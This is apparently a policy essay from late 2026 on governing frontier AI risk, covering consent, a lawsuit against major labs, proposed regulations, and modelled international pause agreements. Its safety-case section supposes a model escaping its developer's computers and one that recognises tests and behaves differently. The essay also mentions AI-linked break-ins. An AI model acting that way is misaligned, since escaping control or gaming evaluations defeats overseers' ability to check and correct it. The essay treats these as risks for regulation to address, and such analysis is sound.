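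Getting everyone's permission would be impossible. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but points out that an absolute right would let any pedestrian forbid all driving. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because pedestrians also ride in buses and eat food delivered by lorries, and drivers have to follow rules and carry insurance.

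AI development doesn't yet meet Hansson's standard. The farmer might gain from new medicines, but nobody has promised them to her, while the owners of AI companies have already become enormously rich. No one could compensate her, either. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Governments could bring AI closer to the standard by sharing the gains widely and limiting the danger, but they could not compensate people who had died.

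In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström showed that he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. The strongest objection is that delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as someone dying of a disease that AI could cure next year. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save her, which favours delay, but a government that forbids a company to develop a cure does somewhat more than fail to save. Because no policy has everyone's consent, a fair procedure for choosing one is more important, and a company's own deliberations are not a fair procedure for everyone else.

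In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a related criticism of the scholars who study human extinction. They argued that a small, unrepresentative group had built the field on a few contested beliefs, including that technology should transform humanity and that the number of people in the far future matters enormously. People with those beliefs might accept dangers that most of humanity would reject. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider range of ethical views and more democratic ways of deciding. Many people at AI companies come from the same circles, so the criticism fits them at least as well, and they have far more power than the scholars. Democracy wouldn't guarantee caution, since voters who fear China might choose to race. They would at least be choosing the risk for themselves, though people in other countries would have no vote.

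Polls suggest Americans would choose to go slower. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or at all. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. The institute campaigns for slowing AI down, and few people will say they want something before it is proven safe. But Gallup does not campaign on the issue, and its question stated the trade-off. Neither survey shows how much people would give up for safety, for example whether they would forgo a cure for a parent's illness.

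It is also unclear how much public support a company should need. In October 2025 thousands of people, including several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in." Carlsmith had not signed, mainly because he was unsure what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should require beyond ordinary democratic decisions. That is a fair question, but the case for asking people first is much stronger for a technology that he thinks has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future.

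### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, the non-profit groups Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic way to prevent catastrophes that their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

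The groups rely on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They don't have to prove recklessness, because a violation doesn't generally depend on what a company knew or intended. Athrappully describes three public policies that the groups say the companies have violated: developing frontier AI safely, not creating a public nuisance, and protecting computers from unauthorised access. The groups also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

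To sue under section 17200, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, Head Topics reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this part of the case is more plausible than it may sound.

The groups' best evidence is probably the break-ins of 2026, because they have already happened and involved other people's computers. The executives' warnings are more mixed as evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. He added that there would be great companies in the meantime. An earlier plaintiff, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, admitted in Today Headline's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*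 that Altman was probably joking. Hubinger's statement that he earnestly believes AI could kill everyone is much harder to dismiss.

The groups are most likely to struggle to win the injunction they want, which would forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their current best. A judge may well accept that hacking into computers is a nuisance and order companies to test their models more securely, yet not agree to freeze an industry because of a catastrophe that experts disagree about. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. An order from San Francisco also wouldn't bind developers in China.

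Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded to Florida that it had paused training its most capable models and that policies should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November. The San Francisco case had just begun, and the companies had not yet publicly answered the complaint.

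## What would make a developer's caution binding?

A company that promises to stop if its AI becomes too dangerous usually decides for itself what counts as too dangerous and whether a model has reached that point. It also loses money if it stops. Such a promise can fail even if nobody lies. Suppose a company has promised not to train a model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its five experts put the chance at 0.4%, 0.7%, 1%, 2% and 4%. The company can go ahead if it uses the middle estimate, which is 1%, but not if it uses the average, which is 1.6%. With a rival about to launch a better model, the managers will probably convince themselves that the middle estimate is the right one to use.

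The company can also rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Even a company that keeps its promise can't make its rivals keep theirs. According to InfoCom, Amodei argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. A developer is bound only if someone else sets the limit or judges whether the company has reached it, and if breaking the limit would be worse for the company than stopping.

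### The Accord and the two essays of 30 November

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, leaves most of these decisions with the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore choose an auditor and a test that suit it. It should fix the problems they find, but none of the four layers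 specifies when it has to stop.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the White House on 3 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines are for setting up the checks and don't specify what an auditor would have to find before a company held back a model.

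Amodei wants Congress to go much further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details of his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks before they release a model, and also when they start training one or using it internally. They would publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or licensed third parties would test and audit models. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to society.
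3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

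A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles of their own in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and this limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They want the limit even for a perfectly aligned system, because people might not be able to control something they can't understand. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They add that OpenAI would prefer not to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control of the future.

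This is a surprisingly strong commitment from a company that exists to build such systems, but outsiders can't yet hold OpenAI to it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei would settle these questions by law, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that the laboratories agree among themselves.

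### A fixed limit on risk

Other dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 a year for an accident that badly damages a reactor's core, and one in 100,000 a year for an accident that releases a lot of radiation before people nearby can leave. Aviation regulators expect any single kind of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

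Hubinger estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at above 10%, or about 1% a year. That is roughly 1,000 times the nuclear benchmark for a large release of radiation, and an AI catastrophe would be far worse. If a large release eventually killed 10,000 people, the benchmark would allow an average of 0.1 deaths a year for each reactor. With eight billion lives at stake, the yearly chance of extinction from AI would have to be below about one in 80 billion to keep the average that low.

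A regulator could forbid a company to train a model until outside assessors put the risk below a limit like this, but nobody could honestly show that a model met it. Aircraft engineers reach their very low risk estimates by combining the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. AI developers have no such failure rates, and a second AI that watches the first may share its flaws. Even nuclear reactors have done worse than the benchmark. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total and at least five had melted down, or one per 2,900 years of operation, although many were never built to the American standard.

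A numerical limit is therefore much better for rejecting a model than for approving one. A regulator shouldn't believe a company that claims a risk of one in 80 billion, but a model whose own developers put the risk at 1% would fail either industry's standards. The regulator would also have to choose the assessors and decide in advance how to combine their estimates, or the companies could argue over averages, as in the example above.

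### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument before taking a risky step, and can't proceed until a regulator or independent assessor accepts it. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

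A company might claim that its model can't escape from the company's computers. It could argue that the model lacks the skill, that the security system would catch it, or that it wouldn't try. An assessor can then look for the weakest part of the argument. As models improve, the company can no longer argue that its model lacks the skill, and has to rely on its security or on the model's good behaviour. Test results are also weaker evidence about a capable model, because it may recognise a test and behave differently.

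People can also write a safety case for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who produced the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake could easily do the same, so the assessors need enough time and skill to challenge the argument.

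In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites a judgment by the AI Futures Project that safety cases would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it. These figures are only a judgment, but they suggest that even people who favour this remedy don't expect it to be enough by itself.

### Evaluators inside the company

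The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would work inside a company continuously, so they could examine its work without waiting for an accident or a finished model. According to NDTV Profit, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments. They could investigate incidents and publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

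However, the company still decides what to do about a bad report from these evaluators, and it can end the arrangement if it agreed to it voluntarily. It can also use the confidentiality rules to hide the most important evidence, as the heavy redactions in METR's study of Anthropic suggest. A law could fix much of this by letting evaluators give the full evidence to a regulator in private, and by preventing the company from dismissing them or choosing their replacements.

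Evaluators with full access to a company's work may still not understand what they see. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do. Embedded evaluators would therefore be most useful for catching a company that knew about a problem and continued anyway.

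### A wait before a model improves its successors

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company can still use the model for safety and security research once it judges that internal use is safe. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, which he compares to a "control rod" that keeps the loop of AI improving AI from accelerating out of control.

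A fixed wait slows a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. Suppose each generation of models takes four months to build, and the company can't start the next until it can use the latest one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. If AI later cut the building time to two weeks, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to about fifteen weeks, more than seven times as long. Anthropic's 14-day wait would only double the two-week cycle. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could continue with older models.

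Anthropic currently decides which models count as advancing the frontier and when the wait is over. Under Amodei's law, an agency could at least extend the wait. A company might still avoid it by releasing many improvements too small to trigger it, or by labelling research as safety work when it also makes models more capable. Evaluators would struggle to trace which model had contributed to each piece of code. Amodei acknowledged in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier for companies to get round than tests of how a model behaves.

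A waiting period also does nothing unless people use it to learn something and can act on what they find. It should therefore end only when evaluators have finished the tests that the regulator set beforehand, with 60 or 90 days as the minimum.

### Standards tied to capability

Capability standards would let developers move quickly while models are weak and require stronger safeguards as models become dangerous. When a model crosses a threshold, a regulator would check whether its safeguards are good enough, and could forbid further training or use until they are. This requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate.

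OpenAI proposes using *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, its perplexity over a long text is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. The measure is precise, and OpenAI has decided to publish its progress even though competitors could learn from it. Amodei has welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

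But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can become much more dangerous without getting better at that. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare across laboratories, Diario TI reports. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. If regulators used perplexity alone, a company could stay just short of a threshold and make its model more capable by other means.

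OpenAI wants the test at the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. That seems a sensible place to start, since most other safeguards depend on it. Someone would still have to decide how much monitoring is enough, and if the companies decide, they would face the same conflict of interest.

### A power to stop

A regulator that finds a dangerous model needs the power to act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The separate AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way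 to shut their systems down.

The word "imminent" could make the power too weak. The danger in a training run may come from a model that won't exist for another three months, and that model may be finished before officials can prove the danger. Amodei's version is broader because it would let officials act against an unacceptable risk or a missing safeguard.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put the burden of proof on the developer. The bill, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced development until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, and superintelligence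 would remain illegal. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The FRONTIER Act lets development continue unless an official intervenes, while the Sanders and Casar bill blocks it until an official approves it. The difference matters because officials often do nothing, and the commerce secretary works for a president who has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Requiring approval first is safer when nobody can measure the danger well, but it could delay useful and fairly harmless systems for years.

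### Liability after the harm

Courts can also punish carelessness. A victim sues, and the company pays if a judge or jury decides it didn't take enough care. Amodei would keep this liability even for companies that had obeyed all the new rules. Regulators can't foresee everything, and if obeying the rules were a complete defence, a company that discovered a danger the rules didn't cover would have less reason to deal with it.

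Liability works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. At Jones's value of $10 million a life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. A company worth $1.3 trillion could pay at most 13% of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would reflect only a small part of the harm, and if everyone died, no one would be left to sue. Courts could narrow the gap by awarding much larger damages after small accidents that could easily have been huge, and lawmakers could require insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the company, though they might be unable to cover the worst cases.

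### What Congress might pass

None of these rules was federal law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the bipartisan package it came from could be ready for a vote in December. On 4 December, AP still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading ideas include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports.

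Democrats take control of both chambers in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. A law that Trump would sign is much more likely than an override, and he has favoured self-policing. An existing executive order also rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Stricter states may therefore act first, unless Congress stops them.

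### Who would the rules protect?

Leading companies helped to write many of these proposals. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who expects the proposals to shut out everyone else, argues that rules for frontier laboratories suit companies that can afford many lawyers. Such *regulatory capture*, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, is a real possibility.

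Most start-ups don't train frontier models. Amodei's principles would exempt them, and the FRONTIER Act would put the lightest requirements on companies that only use other developers' AI. A new company that did want to reach the frontier would face extra costs, but even a $20 million audit would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training programme. The bigger danger is that the leading companies will influence what the tests measure. A regulator should be suspicious if a company supplies both the test and the results.

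Companies might also support a weak federal law to escape stricter state ones. The draft package that included the FRONTIER Act would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. Trahan's office said these include frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A good test of his sincerity will be whether Anthropic opposes a bill that prevents states from exceeding it, particularly after the leaked draft that Calvin criticised.

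Le Pogam also worries that officials could abuse the power to halt a company. A president could use it to punish a company that criticised him, or to help a friend's company catch up. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, a time limit on each order and a quick appeal to a court. Fixed thresholds would help too, since officials would have less freedom to spare a favoured company or single out an enemy. No procedure can remove the risk completely, but without a procedure for halting companies, a few unelected executives decide whether to stop.

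### Would a foreign rival comply?

An American law might make the world more dangerous if China kept racing. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower six months behind, a monthly risk ceiling cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and requiring the leader to use older models for research cuts it to 68%. But if the follower races, the overall chance of a catastrophe rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the older-model rule. Both rules slow the leader mostly at the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up.

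The older-model rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, so this is a serious objection to relying on the wait alone. The timing of the slowdown matters a lot. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety from the beginning, the global risk falls to 41%. All these results assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the risk is 86% even under that plan, because the follower still develops dangerous models.

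Better security and tighter export controls could give the leader more time. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely. This is because the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but has less to copy as it gets closer. Halving the rate at which ideas leak extends the time to about 15 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5. The Business Times reports that Amodei supports three bills to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and that lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill.

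The alternative is for both countries to agree to pause and to check on each other. Inspectors could count chips and audit data centres, and each country would train AI only where the other could inspect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, perhaps the closest precedent.

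Gan asks how long an agreement to pause could last. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country detects the cheating in time, both return to racing. If the probability of detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), which falls to 2.5 when p is about 32%. To deter cheating, inspectors therefore need about a one in three chance of finding a secret programme in time for the other country to respond.

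Detecting a secret programme in time gets harder during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A programme that starts on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7. Inspectors have to work faster and faster to keep the same chance of finding it in time, and the cost eventually exceeds what the countries gain from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

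These dates are illustrations, since no evidence supports the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. They also depend heavily on how dangerous a race would be. At the 80% risk from racing in Gan's main scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't be credible. After six months of safety research, racing is less deadly and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. More evenly matched rivals also have less time to respond. Still, the model gives good reason to expect that a treaty that works in its first year may need much stronger inspections by its third.

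### Is pacing too weak?

People who want a complete halt think Amodei's plan would still let companies reach the most dangerous systems, just a little later. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's reply to the essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws.

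Pacing could become a stop if the authorities enforced it strictly. Under Amodei's fifth principle, they could block a model that lacked adequate safeguards, and if nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe, no company could build one. The critics are right that this depends on how demanding the standard is, which Amodei's outline leaves to lawmakers and regulators. If they let companies pass with the best safeguards available at the time, the rule would never stop the whole industry.

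Advocates of stopping have also described how a ban might end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting research that leads to more capable general AI while allowing safe, narrow systems. Countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had succeeded for years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a globally monitored project could proceed with care. These conditions are more demanding than Amodei's, but a thoughtful critic should be able to state conditions of this kind.

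Such a ban would need inspections for far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. A limit on new chips would help, because growth in computing power shortens the time to respond. In his model, if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. Countries that wanted a long pause would therefore need to restrict chip production as well as training, and persuade each other to accept the inspections.
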